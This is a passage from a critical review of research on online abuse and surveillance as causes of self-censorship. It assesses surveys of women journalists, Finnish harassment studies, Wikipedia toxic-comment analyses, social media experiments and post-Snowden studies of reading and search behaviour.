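| Taken legal action | 8% | 14% |

UN Women called the change in self-censorship a 50% increase, which is correct in relative terms, and the absolute increase is 15 percentage points. Posetti and colleagues ran a standard significance test and found that chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. Their arithmetic is right, but the test assumes two separate random samples. Neither sample was random, and some women may be in both.

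The test also can't rule out a change in who chose to answer. Suppose 20% of women journalists self-censored because of abuse in each of the two years. If these women were twice as likely as others to complete the survey, 33% of respondents would report self-censorship, and if they were three times as likely, 43% would. A somewhat different set of mailing lists could therefore produce most of the reported rise without any change in behaviour.

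The other rows of the table give some reason to suspect this. The proportion of journalists who had experienced abuse barely changed, while every measure of serious consequences rose by half or more. Attacks may have become worse without reaching more people, or the 2025 sample may have included more of the women who had suffered most. Time may also have contributed, because the questions about offline attacks, the police and legal action cover a respondent's whole past, and a woman who answered both surveys had five more years to report on in the second. UN Women's headline about police reports doubling refers to the share of respondents who had ever made a report, not to police statistics.

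Posetti has sometimes described the comparison more confidently than the reports do. According to the April report, the two surveys used different samples. But Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists*, published in October 2026, quotes her as saying that the team surveyed "this group" in 2020 and repeated the survey five years later, which a reader would reasonably take to mean that the same women answered twice.

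The reported rise could also be too small. ICFJ describes the 30% figure for 2020 as a share of respondents who had experienced online violence, but the April report treats it as a share of all 714 women who answered. If ICFJ is right, the figure comparable with 45% would be about 22%.

The survey also probably missed many women who had left public life, because it circulated through professional networks that people tend to leave when they change careers. It did reach at least one of them, a journalist who had resigned in December 2023 under what she called "relentless pressure" and was still out of work. If most of the women worst affected in 2020 had left public life by 2025, the survey would understate how many women abuse has silenced.

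Nobody can tell from the published data which of these errors is largest. The survey answers are consistent with either a large rise in self-censorship or no rise.

### How much of the abuse involved AI

The survey asked women whether, to the best of their knowledge, any of the abuse they had experienced involved AI. Of the 558 who answered, 24% said yes, 72% said no, and the rest preferred not to say. The published results include no "don't know" category. A target may recognise a fake image, but she usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a threat, so the true figure could be higher than 24%. It could also be lower if some women said yes because they thought a recommendation algorithm had spread the abuse.

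In a separate list of types of abuse, 6% of women ticked "deepfakes or manipulated images/video". This category includes pictures edited by hand, yet the April report says that 6% of respondents "had been 'deepfaked'". Among journalists the figure was 4.5%, or about 16 women. Most of the AI-assisted abuse women reported therefore seems to have been something other than fake pictures, and neither report explains what it was.

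In December, Posetti and colleagues concluded that there was "strong evidence" that AI already plays a significant role in online violence against women in public life. The survey is good evidence that many of these women believe it does. It provides much less evidence about whether AI silences them, because neither report compares women who experienced AI-assisted abuse with women who experienced only other kinds.

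By the published figures, about 159 of the journalists self-censored on social media and about 61 reported AI-assisted abuse. Even if all 61 were among the 159, they would make up less than two-fifths of that group, so most of the self-censorship came from women who had not reported any AI-assisted abuse. The rise in self-censorship since 2020 corresponds to about 54 women in the 2025 sample, so AI-assisted abuse could account for anywhere from none to all of it.

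Comparing the two groups of women directly would help, but it would not isolate AI's contribution. People who make deepfakes may choose prominent women, who attract more of every kind of abuse. Much else also changed between 2020 and 2025, and Posetti and colleagues point to rising authoritarianism and to technology companies that face few consequences for abuse on their platforms. ICFJ's interviewees had already described deepfakes before ChatGPT existed. However, the survey closed in November 2025, shortly before Grok users began making sexualised images of women on a huge scale.

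### Random samples in Finland

Researchers can avoid the recruitment problem by starting with a list of everyone in a profession and drawing names at random. *The price of speaking out* (Oksanen) describes a survey that did this at five Finnish universities. Between April and June 2020, the team emailed a randomly chosen half of the research and teaching staff at each one. Half of those emailed replied, giving 2,492 responses. Respondents were similar to the rest in age and gender, though they may have had more or less experience of harassment.

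In the previous six months, 30% of the academics surveyed had experienced online harassment related to their work. Those who often took part in public debate, by appearing in the media every month or posting on social media every week, were about twice as likely to be targets as their less visible colleagues.

Most of the harassers were not anonymous. About 43% of victims knew the perpetrator, and another 33% recognised the person's real name. Only 24% of perpetrators were anonymous or used a pseudonym. Cheap AI-run accounts would mainly add to this last group, which was the smallest in Finland in 2020. They might make it much larger, but exposing fake accounts would not help a target who is worried about a colleague.

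The same research group also surveyed representative samples of 510 local politicians and 695 media professionals. *Self-censorship among online harassment targets* (Celuch, Oksa and colleagues, 2023) reports that 64% of the politicians and 58% of the media professionals had experienced work-related online harassment. Across the professions the group studied, about one in five of those harassed reported self-censorship, according to Tampere University's *Coping with online harassment depends on social media skills* (2024). The rough equivalent for journalists in the UN Women survey was 60%.

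Recruitment probably explains only part of this difference. Finland is a safe country with high trust in institutions, and its samples included men. The women in the UN Women survey also seem to have suffered worse abuse. Of the journalists, 22% had gone to the police at some point in their careers, and 13% said they had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder connected with online violence. In Finland, only 3% of harassed academics had gone to the police, and more than half of those threatened with violence did not consider the threat serious enough to report.

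If the lower Finnish rate of one in five applies to the media professionals who had been harassed, then about 12% of the whole profession was holding something back, even in a country where journalists are comparatively safe.

In the Finnish surveys, Celuch and colleagues also found that self-censorship was associated with more frequent and severe harassment, with public visibility and with being a woman. Academics who felt supported by colleagues reported less of it, as did politicians and media professionals who felt supported by their closest supervisor. This fits the rule for deciding whether to speak, since support reduces the harm of an attack. However, the surveys can't establish that support prevents silence, because people who withdraw from public debate for other reasons may also come to feel less supported.

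### Fear among people who were never attacked

Surveys of targets leave out the witnesses, on whom the case for deterrence largely depends. *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* (Stevens, Enock and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about them. It reports a June 2023 survey of 1,992 UK adults about 15 kinds of online harm. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The sample was not random, and people who do paid surveys online may be unusually comfortable online. But it did not depend on networks of anti-abuse campaigners, and it allowed a comparison between women and men.

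Men and women had seen similar amounts of harmful content overall. Men reported being the targets of more hate speech, trolling and threats of physical violence, while women reported being the targets of more misogyny, cyberstalking and cyberflashing (being sent unwanted sexual images).

Women were nevertheless more afraid of all 15 harms. Only 23% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with 40% of men, and the gap was about the same for challenging content they disagreed with. Among people who had any fear of being targeted, 59% of women and 41% of men said this fear made them less likely to share opinions.

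When asked where these fears came from, 65% of women and 60% of men named the media, and only about 30% of each named something that had happened to them. Almost half of women were afraid of image-based sexual abuse, although only 8% had seen any online in the past year. This is the strongest sign in these surveys that attacks can deter people who are not targets. Press coverage may add to this deterrent effect, since a news story about harassment can convince readers that speaking is dangerous even if it also builds support for better protection.

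The connection between fear and silence is uncertain. Stevens and colleagues ran 84 statistical tests, each comparing one fear with one online activity, controlling for gender, age and internet use. People who feared trolling, for example, were less comfortable sharing opinions. But even if none of these fears and activities were related, about four of the 84 tests would be statistically significant by chance. Anxious people may also be more afraid of abuse and less willing to post, without one causing the other.

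More women than men said that fear made them share fewer photographs (54% compared with 40%), which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 23% of each sex were comfortable sharing photographs of themselves. Perhaps women would have been keener than men to share them without that fear. Or people may not be very good at judging why they hold back.

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties. In *Online Harassment and Hate Among Media Professionals* (2023), Celuch, Latikka and colleagues presented 695 Finnish media professionals with a death threat that someone else had received. Respondents felt more anxious when the victim was closer to them. This suggests that attacks affect witnesses emotionally, but the experiment did not measure whether anxious respondents later published less.

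### Why ask people at all

Records of behaviour, such as counts of posts before and after an attack, can't include the posts a target decided not to write, but she can report that decision. She may also know that she now avoids certain subjects while posting as often as ever, which is the kind of change Penney expects from people who have been chilled.

A target's account of how abuse changed what she says depends on a guess about what she would have said if nobody had attacked her. Someone who was losing interest in politics anyway may blame the abuse. A reporter who takes pride in standing up to threats may not admit, even to herself, that she now chooses safer stories.

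A more informative survey would sample journalists at random from union or press-card records, including lapsed ones, and include the same people every year. Respondents would report how many times in the past month they had dropped a subject, and why. Targets would also describe the attacks, since they know what these looked like better than they know whether AI was involved.

Researchers can survey the same people over time. Oksanen's team did this with people who might send abuse, surveying 8,806 people in six European countries between 2022 and 2024. Depending on the country, 7–10% admitted to having sent offensive and threatening messages in the previous six months. Researchers could follow targets in the same way and compare their answers with what they posted.

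## What targets do: activity on Wikipedia and social media after abuse

Counts of edits and posts don't depend on anyone's memory, and they include people who would never answer a survey about abuse. In most studies that use such counts, targets become less active after an attack, but the drop is usually small, and it is hard to tell how much of it the attack caused.

### Wikipedia editors before and after an insult

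Wikipedia suits this research because it keeps a public record of nearly everything its volunteers do. Each registered editor has a talk page where others can leave messages, and the page's history preserves even messages the editor later deletes. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed 57 million of these messages, covering 8.5 million editors, six languages and about 20 years.

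Smirnov and colleagues scored the comments with Perspective, a program that several newspapers use to screen readers' comments. It gives each text six scores between 0 and 1, each for a different kind of offensive language. They called a comment toxic if any score reached 0.8, which roughly means that eight out of ten human raters would object to it.

Their measure of activity was the active day, a day on which someone made at least one edit. For each editor who had received a toxic comment, they counted active days in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after. Editors tend to drift away over time whether or not anyone insults them, so the researchers also needed a comparison group. They chose editors who had received only non-toxic comments and had been about equally active beforehand. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' changes:

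Δ = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after non-toxic − before non-toxic).

If insulted editors went from 20 active days to 17, for example, and the others went from 20 to 19, Δ would be −2.

| Wikipedia edition | Change in active days over 100 days (Δ) | Editors who received a toxic comment |
|---|---|---|
| English | −1.2 | 36,332 |
| German | −0.5 | 10,346 |
| French | −1.9 | 2,239 |
| Spanish | −0.6 | 2,446 |
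| Italian | −0.3 | 3,567 |
| Russian | −1.2 | 1,134 |

All six drops are statistically significant. They are weak evidence of which language's editors are most sensitive, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in French as in Italian. The averages also combine editors who carried on as before with others who stopped completely.

Smirnov and colleagues multiplied the loss per editor by the number of editors affected to get a total loss of 265 "human-years" for English Wikipedia and 5 for Russian Wikipedia. A human-year here is a year's worth of active days, so a day with one small correction counts as much as a day spent writing an article.

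They studied permanent departures separately. On English Wikipedia, 47% of editors stop after their first edit, while only 0.7% of those who reach a hundredth edit stop there. At every stage, editors were more likely to leave after an edit that had drawn a toxic comment. Newcomers who received one after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue.

### Why the editors might have left anyway

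Suppose an editor rewrites an article about a disputed border. Someone reverses her changes, the two argue for a week, the opponent insults her, and she stops editing Wikipedia. The dispute led to both the insult and her departure, and she might have left even if her opponent had stayed polite.

The comparison group doesn't solve this problem, because Smirnov and colleagues matched it on how much people edited, not on whether they were in a dispute. Many of the non-toxic comments were presumably questions or thanks. Vandals are also a problem, because someone who fills articles with obscenities is likely to attract insults and then a block from an administrator. In the data, that would look like a toxic comment driving an editor away.

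Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider conflict could explain part of the effect. They titled their April 2023 preprint *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but in the title of the December journal version they wrote only that such comments "are associated with" reduced activity. They also cite a 2015 survey in which some editors said that harassment had made them stop editing. The survey is a good reason to believe that toxic comments have some effect, but it doesn't show how much of the 1.2 days is due to them. A stricter test would compare editors in equally bitter disputes, only some of whom were insulted.

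The estimate for permanent departures has another weakness. The researchers linked each toxic comment to the recipient's most recent edit. If an editor edits again an hour later, only comments that arrive within that hour can be linked to the earlier edit, but if the editor has left for good, even a comment that arrives a month later is linked to their last edit. This would produce a link between toxic comments and leaving even if nobody read the comments. The bias makes toxic comments look more strongly linked to leaving than they are, though it may be small, since angry comments tend to arrive soon after the edit that provoked them.

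Classifiers also make mistakes. To test the effect of these errors, Smirnov and colleagues took real editing histories, removed one active day from each person in a made-up "insulted" group, and then moved some people into the wrong group. The errors mostly made the estimated loss smaller than the true one. The researchers also repeated the main English analysis with classifier thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9. Targets typically lost between half a day and two days of activity, and they lost more after more severe comments.

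These checks deal well with random errors. But a program that reacts to swearing will flag heated arguments more often than calm ones, and cause and effect are hardest to separate in heated arguments. The larger drop after severe comments doesn't establish causation either, because the worst insults probably come from the most heated disputes.

On balance, it seems likely that toxic comments drive some editors away, especially new ones, and that the published figures overstate how many.

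### A simulated attack on newcomers

Smirnov and colleagues also simulated what would happen to English Wikipedia if toxic comments became much more common. Simulated editors joined at the rate real ones had over a 2,000-day period, and after each edit they either stayed or left. Their chance of leaving after every edit was the one observed after real edits that drew no toxic comment in the mildest version, and after real edits that drew one in the harshest. The researchers then followed the group for another 2,000 days.

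In the harshest version, almost no editors were left at the end. Small differences in the chance of leaving add up because they apply at every edit. If the chance is 1% per edit, about 37% of editors remain after 100 edits, compared with only 13% if it is 2%.

In a more realistic version, attackers targeted only newcomers, after their first and second edits. This also greatly reduced the number of active editors. Insulting every newcomer by hand would take a large group of dedicated people, but a language model could write the comments for very little. The attacker would still need accounts that administrators hadn't blocked.

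The simulation assumes that toxic comments caused all of the extra departures in the historical data. It also assumes that people react to a fiftieth toxic comment as they did to the first, although most editors in the data who received any had received only one. It leaves out any defensive response, although real administrators could restrict who may write on a newcomer's talk page. The simulation is therefore best read as a warning about which editors are easiest to lose rather than as a forecast.

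### Hiding toxic posts from readers

An experiment can avoid the problem of disputes by randomly varying people's exposure to abuse. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues did this with a browser extension. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. Over the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 participants chosen at random.

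The extension used the Detoxify classifier to hide anything that scored above 0.3, a much lower threshold than the Wikipedia study's. It removed about 7% of what these participants would have seen, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73% lower than in the control group's feeds. Most of these posts disappeared within half a second, and others moved up to fill the gap.

People with cleaner feeds spent less time on the sites. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7%. The estimate for Twitter was also negative but could easily be due to chance. Participants spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other social networks and messaging sites, which seems to account for most of the lost time. The overall drop in engagement was small, and only marginally significant when the margin of error was calculated more cautiously.

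The effect on how much people posted was weaker. On desktop computers, posts and reactions such as likes fell slightly on Facebook, rose slightly on YouTube and did not clearly change on Twitter. Tweets from participants' phones, where the extension did not work, fell by about 0.9 a day from an average of 2.8, though the data covered only some days. The average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This fits Penney's view that people adopt the norms they see around them.

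This is some evidence against the idea that witnesses fall silent. If seeing abuse of others stops people from posting, hiding it should lead them to post more, and there is little sign that it did. *Exposure to online abuse of politicians does not scare citizens away* reports a similar result from a Danish experiment. The 2,000 participants were no less willing to take part in politics after seeing examples of such abuse, and some may have become more willing.

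Neither experiment rules out an effect on witnesses. The Danish participants reported only what they intended to do. The American participants were heavy social media users who had already put up with a good deal of unpleasantness, and anyone who had left Twitter because of abuse could not have seen the advertisements. Most of what the extension hid was ordinary rudeness. An organised campaign against a colleague might frighten a journalist in a way that swearing among strangers does not.

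### Why readers stay when targets leave

Abuse is hard to ignore, which can attract other readers as well as repel the target. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this took time and earned them nothing. They attribute this to curiosity. Participants did not necessarily enjoy the posts, and there were some signs that they wanted more money to read hateful ones. Motte (2025) found that toxic tweets by members of the US Congress also attracted extra engagement.

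Curious readers can follow a quarrel at no risk, but its target has to worry about what comes next. Suppose an insult drives away someone who used a site for half an hour a day, and 1,000 readers each stay two seconds longer because of the quarrel. The site would gain about 33 minutes of use and lose 30, so its total traffic would look healthy even though the target had stopped posting.

The hiding experiment doesn't contradict the Wikipedia study, because it mostly measured how people respond to abuse of others. Even participants who were targets got limited protection from the extension, since their followers and employers could still read what it hid from them.

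### Experiments that tried to help targets

Two experiments came closer to testing the effect of abuse on its targets. For *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2021), Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 tweets that contained slurs (nearly all about disability) or denied the Holocaust, and reported a random half to Twitter. Over the next three weeks, users who had received a reported tweet as a reply were 10% more active, measured by their tweets and likes, than users who had received an unreported one. The difference was 13% where human raters had judged the tweet to be an attack.

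This is some of the best evidence that dealing with abuse makes targets more active again, but the effect is suspiciously large. Reporting a tweet raised the chance that Twitter would remove it by only 1.4 percentage points. If removals explained the whole 10% increase in targets' activity, each one would have had to raise the target's activity by about 700%. Twitter also took less visible action, such as temporary locks, against at least 6.6% of the reported accounts. Even if reporting caused all of these actions, each one would have had to more than double the target's activity. The reported users did not become less active overall, so it is unclear what their targets were responding to. The true effect is probably smaller than 10%.

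The other experiment took place under an authoritarian government that had jailed people for up to four years over their posts. *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) does not name the country, to protect the organisation that ran the experiment. The organisation reported abusive tweets and sent messages that condemned the harasser and supported the target. It randomly chose whether to send these messages publicly or privately, and did not intervene for a control group.

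Twitter decided that the reported tweets were not harassment, and the harassers carried on. But targets who received private support became slightly more active than the control group (by 0.09 standard deviations), and targets who received public support became slightly less active (by 0.06). Neither group's difference from the control group is statistically significant, but the difference between the two support groups is. Followers of the publicly supported targets also replied to, shared and liked their posts less, and this lasted throughout the study.

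Ferrali and Larreguy think the public messages drew attention to the targets and made them and their followers afraid of retaliation. The experiment did not measure fear, and followers may instead have disliked an outside organisation's involvement. Still, activity fell among witnesses, as the deterrence model predicts, in a country where the government punishes people for posting. Denmark and the United States in 2022 were much safer places to run the same test.

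### Politicians and journalists after waves of abuse

Politicians are easier to track than most targets because they post often and their departures are public. Belschner (2023), in *The Cost of Doing Politics Online*, studied candidates in Germany's 2021 election and found that those who received severe abuse tweeted about 15% less over the following days. She compared changes in their activity with changes among other candidates, which controls for campaign-wide shifts in activity but not for events that affect one candidate, such as a gaffe that prompts both angry replies and a party order to keep quiet.

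In a December 2025 article on the same election, *Online toxicity and political equality*, Belschner describes later work with Linn Sandberg on 875,028 messages. The drop in tweeting was largest among right-wing candidates and candidates who were themselves abusive. If some of the tweets they didn't send would have been insults, part of this apparent chilling effect benefited everyone else.

Evidence from Brazil supports a more worrying reading. *Online misogyny against female candidates in the 2022 Brazilian elections* (Koch, Ghawi and colleagues, 2025) followed women candidates for eleven months. The women tweeted less after weeks in which they had received more misogynistic abuse, according to a summary by the researchers' university, TUM. Because the study followed the same women over time, lasting differences between them can't explain the result. The election calendar might explain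 some of it, since abuse and campaigning both peak around an election and candidates have less to tweet about afterwards.

The evidence on journalists is much weaker. *The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 women journalists on Twitter and concluded that they waited about a day longer to post again after heavy attacks. But in one place the article describes the gaps after heavy attacks as longer, and in another as slightly shorter. It also defines a heavy attack by the share of hostile replies, not their number, so a post with a single reply qualifies if that reply is hostile. Because of these problems, the study can't support a claim in either direction.

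Jarman's *Toll of Trolls* examines whether politicians leave politics after abuse, rather than just tweet less for a week. It combines about 14 million tweets directed at 1,247 US state legislators with records of whether they ran again between 2018 and 2023. Women received about twice as much hostility that referred to their sex as men did. But hostility in the six months before the deadline for declaring a candidacy was less closely associated with leaving politics among women than among men.

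This contradicts a common prediction, but the result is less solid than it sounds. Jarman's main model compares leaving with two alternatives, seeking re-election and running for a different office. The difference between women and men was statistically significant only when leaving was compared with running for a different office, which accounted for fewer than one in ten decisions. The estimates for re-election were too imprecise to show a difference either way. But Jarman reports that a simpler model combining the two alternatives confirmed the main finding.

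Her explanation is that women expect abuse before they enter politics, so those who run are unusually willing to tolerate it. If she is right, abuse could keep many women out of office without causing any legislator to resign. Belschner has a similar concern about Germany, where women candidates did not receive more toxic replies than men but may have avoided Twitter in anticipation of them. Data on sitting legislators and active accounts can't show how many people stayed out of politics or off Twitter for this reason. Researchers would have to start earlier, for instance with party members considering a first campaign, and record which of them run.

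## Surveillance and self-censorship: from the Snowden revelations to a 2026 field experiment

Most people who learn that a government or company collects their data have never suffered for anything they did online. If they hold back anyway, they resemble the witnesses in the deterrence model, who fall silent although nobody has attacked them. Researchers can also randomly assign people to read about surveillance, which is far easier to justify than sending them threats. These studies provide the best causal evidence that people who were never attacked become more cautious, but much less evidence that they say less.

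### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They revealed PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. Because the programme was already several years old, the change that month was in how much the public knew about it.

Penney tested whether this knowledge affected what people read. In his 2016 paper *Chilling Effects* (his later book has the same main title), he tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles, including "dirty bomb", "Nigeria" and "pirates". He took the topics from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

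Penney used an interrupted time series, a design for events that affect everybody at once and so leave no natural control group. The researcher fits one line to the months before the event and another to the months after it, then checks whether the line jumps or changes slope at the break:

views in month t = a + b × t + c × A + d × m.

Here A is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and m is the number of months since the event. The starting level is a, the original monthly trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in the trend is d.

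Penney first estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views a month, over 30% of the total. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, reported that traffic to these articles had "plummeted almost 30 percent". But fighting between Israel and Hamas had drawn huge numbers of readers to the Hamas article in two of the months, including 1.2 million in July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and monthly views, which had been rising by about 41,000 each month, began falling by about 26,000 each month.

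The reversed trend is Penney's main evidence for a lasting chill, but the change in trend was statistically significant only when the Hamas article was left out. Leaving it out was reasonable, since a war gave people another reason to look up Hamas. Still, a result that depends on one article out of 48 is fragile.

### What else fell in June 2013

The estimate from an interrupted time series includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time as the event. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to some of the articles Penney was tracking. A burst of interest just before the revelations tilts the earlier trend line upwards and makes the later fall look larger. The season may matter too, because students read less for school in summer, and the data include only one earlier June for comparison.

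Penney therefore compared the terrorism articles with other groups of articles. He also had 415 online workers rate how sensitive each terrorism topic was, then analysed the 30 most sensitive articles separately, leaving out one with an extreme spike in views.

| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate fall in monthly views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism-related topics (without Hamas) | just under 25% |
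| The 30 most sensitive of these | 26% |
| The other 17 | about 22% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% |
| 26 of the most popular | about 7% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Traffic to the whole site fell by 15%, so Penney subtracts this from the 25% and attributes the remaining 10% to the leaks. Neither the infrastructure articles nor the popular articles had a statistically significant fall in traffic, which supports his conclusion.

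The figure for the other 17 articles is a problem for his explanation. His paper does not report it, but subtracting his results for the 30 most sensitive articles from those for all 47 gives it. The 17 include articles on Iraq, Nigeria, pirates and nationalism, and few people would expect trouble for reading about pirates. If fear caused the fall, the articles on car bombs and chemical weapons should have lost a much larger share of their readers than these did. The difference was only about four percentage points, although readership of the sensitive articles did decline faster in the following months.

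Penney calls the 19% fall in the security articles statistically insignificant, but his appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. He also corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the previous month's, which can make results look more certain than they are. After this correction, the fall in the security articles shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while the fall in the sensitive terrorism articles remained at 25%. This is the paper's strongest evidence for his theory.

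Some readers probably avoided these pages because of the leaks, but the effect was probably well below 25%. Page views can't show who stayed away, which country they lived in, or whether they read about the same subject elsewhere. The effect may also have been brief. Penney cites an analysis of searches on Microsoft's Bing that found that changes in people's privacy behaviour after the leaks "faded quickly".

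### Google searches

For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches before and after the Snowden revelations. They collected weekly data throughout 2013 on 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from a Department of Homeland Security list, and others from young professionals at a shared office in Massachusetts, whom the researchers asked for embarrassing search terms unrelated to national security. Google's 50 top searches of the year served as a rough control group. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

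Searches for terms that seemed likely to get people in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. In the United States, these were the main terms affected. In the other countries, people also searched less for terms that might embarrass them in front of a friend, which worry about the NSA doesn't easily explain. Perhaps the leaks reminded them that searches leave a record that anyone might eventually see.

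The comparison between kinds of search term makes this study more convincing than a simple before-and-after count. However, Google publishes an index from 0 to 100, calculated relative to all searches in a country, instead of the number of searches. If people search more for football and just as much for explosives, the index for explosives falls. Searches for the control and sensitive terms could also have diverged for reasons unrelated to Snowden, though Marthews and Tucker controlled for news coverage and repeated the analysis with other dates.

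Some people may have switched search engines instead of censoring themselves. DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, grew quickly after the leaks but still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic by the end of 2013. Even a competitor that small could have absorbed many of the searches behind the 10% fall if sensitive searches were the ones that moved, because they are a tiny fraction of all searches.

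The results also changed between versions of the paper. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) discussed an early version, which found that searches for sensitive terms fell in the United States but not in other countries. The post called the fall "small but definite" and the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". A 2017 version covered 41 countries and again found significant falls for both kinds of sensitive term, according to the literature review in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). The experiment in that paper avoids the main weakness of the 2013 studies because it randomized who read about surveillance and when.

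### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

Festic and colleagues studied the effects of dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces. Over six weeks in September and October 2023, they sent 19 prompts to 827 people, a sample representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland by gender, age and education. Each prompt contained a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps.

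At every prompt, a new random draw gave each participant a 70% chance of receiving a notification and article that mentioned dataveillance, and a 30% chance of receiving a version that covered the same topic without it. For example, one control article described new abortion bans in some US states, while the dataveillance version described women deleting their period-tracking apps for fear that someone could use the data against them.

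Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. The researchers also asked whether participants felt comfortable searching for sensitive information about it, and asked those who did to paste in a link to what they found. For some topics, the researchers also asked a personal question, such as whether the participant had had a COVID vaccination, which people could decline to answer online.

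Reading about dataveillance reduced comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). It also made people less likely to be comfortable searching (odds ratio 0.87) and disclosing personal information (odds ratio 0.77). If 80 people in 100 would normally be comfortable and 20 would not, the odds of being comfortable are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.87 leaves about 78 people comfortable, and multiplying by 0.77 leaves about 75.

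These effects are small, as Festic and colleagues acknowledge. Women were on average 0.36 points less comfortable than men with sharing opinions, a gap about twice as large as the effect of the articles. But the articles did not reduce women's comfort significantly more than men's. In the British survey by Stevens and colleagues, women were also much less comfortable than men expressing political opinions online, which may reflect greater caution to begin with rather than a stronger reaction to each new warning.

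### Comparing people with themselves

The 0.17-point effect is a within-person effect, meaning it compares each participant's answers after reading about dataveillance with their answers after reading a control article. Someone who is always nervous about posting is nervous in both conditions, so their temperament cannot distort the result. This makes the design good at detecting small effects.

Its main weakness is that the effect of one article may last until the next prompt. A participant who read about period-tracking apps on Monday may still be wary when she gets a control article on Wednesday. That would shrink the measured difference, so the true effect could be larger.

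The between-person analysis tested whether participants who received more dataveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable overall than those who received fewer. Festic and colleagues found no significant relationship for sharing opinions or disclosing information. They found one for searching (p = 0.031), but they had run three such tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would make the result statistically insignificant.

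The researchers conclude that chilling effects are mainly immediate reactions that need not build up into lasting differences between people. That could be true, but the comparison between people was too weak to show it. Participants had a 70% chance of receiving a dataveillance article at every prompt, so most received between 11 and 15 and their exposure differed little. The score for sharing opinions was estimated to be 0.42 points lower for someone who always received such an article than for someone who never did, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. An effect of 0.17 points, or even twice that, could easily go undetected in a comparison that imprecise.

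This experiment therefore does not show whether repeated warnings make people more cautious over time. Researchers would have to give some people many such articles and others none to test that, but Festic and colleagues say that a separate control group was not feasible.

### Did the articles make people feel watched?

According to the theory behind the experiment, news about dataveillance makes people feel watched, and feeling watched makes them hold back. To test the first step, the researchers asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements, such as "My every move is watched online", again from 1 to 5. Reading about dataveillance raised the average score by only 0.04 points.

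The rise in feeling watched is less than a quarter of the fall in comfort. If the articles changed people's answers only by making them feel more watched, a one-point rise in that feeling would have to reduce comfort by more than four points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

The articles may have made readers more cautious for reasons other than feeling watched. The one about period-tracking apps told readers that other women had become afraid and changed their behaviour. If chilling is a form of conformity, as Penney argues, this alone could make readers more cautious. The dataveillance articles may also have been more worrying than the control articles.

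The theory can be partly defended. People probably don't revise a belief as general as "My every move is watched online" because of one article, and most of the variation in the answers was between people rather than from one prompt to the next. A reader might start to worry about her health data without changing her general view of the internet. The researchers did not ask how closely people felt watched on each topic, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

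Changes over the six weeks also fit the theory poorly. Participants felt more watched as the study went on, but their comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points between the first prompt and the last. Familiarity with the study or differences between the topics might explain this.

Festic and colleagues excluded two of the 19 topics, online grooming and household electricity use, because the dataveillance articles on them had not made people feel more watched. Dropping topics after seeing part of the results can exaggerate an effect, but with 17 topics left, the exclusion probably changed little.

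For the deterrence model, whether people changed their behaviour matters more than how the articles affected them. The outcomes are mainly people's reports of how comfortable they felt. Pasting a link and declining to answer a question are closer to real behaviour, but nobody in the experiment published an opinion or decided against publishing one. A fall of 0.17 points could mean that a few people would drop a post they had planned, or that everyone would post as usual and feel slightly worse about it.

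The researchers later held focus groups with 33 of the participants. Nobody had guessed the purpose of the study, which makes it less likely that people were giving the answers they thought were wanted. Some said they held back more in daily life than in the experiment, because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the experiment understates the real effect, though these accounts are self-reported, like the surveys of targets.

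They also report that they could not form a focus group of unaffected people because there were none. This is hard to reconcile with their model, in which individual effects on sharing opinions ranged from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one participant in six was unaffected or became more comfortable.

### Weak effects in Germany and Hong Kong

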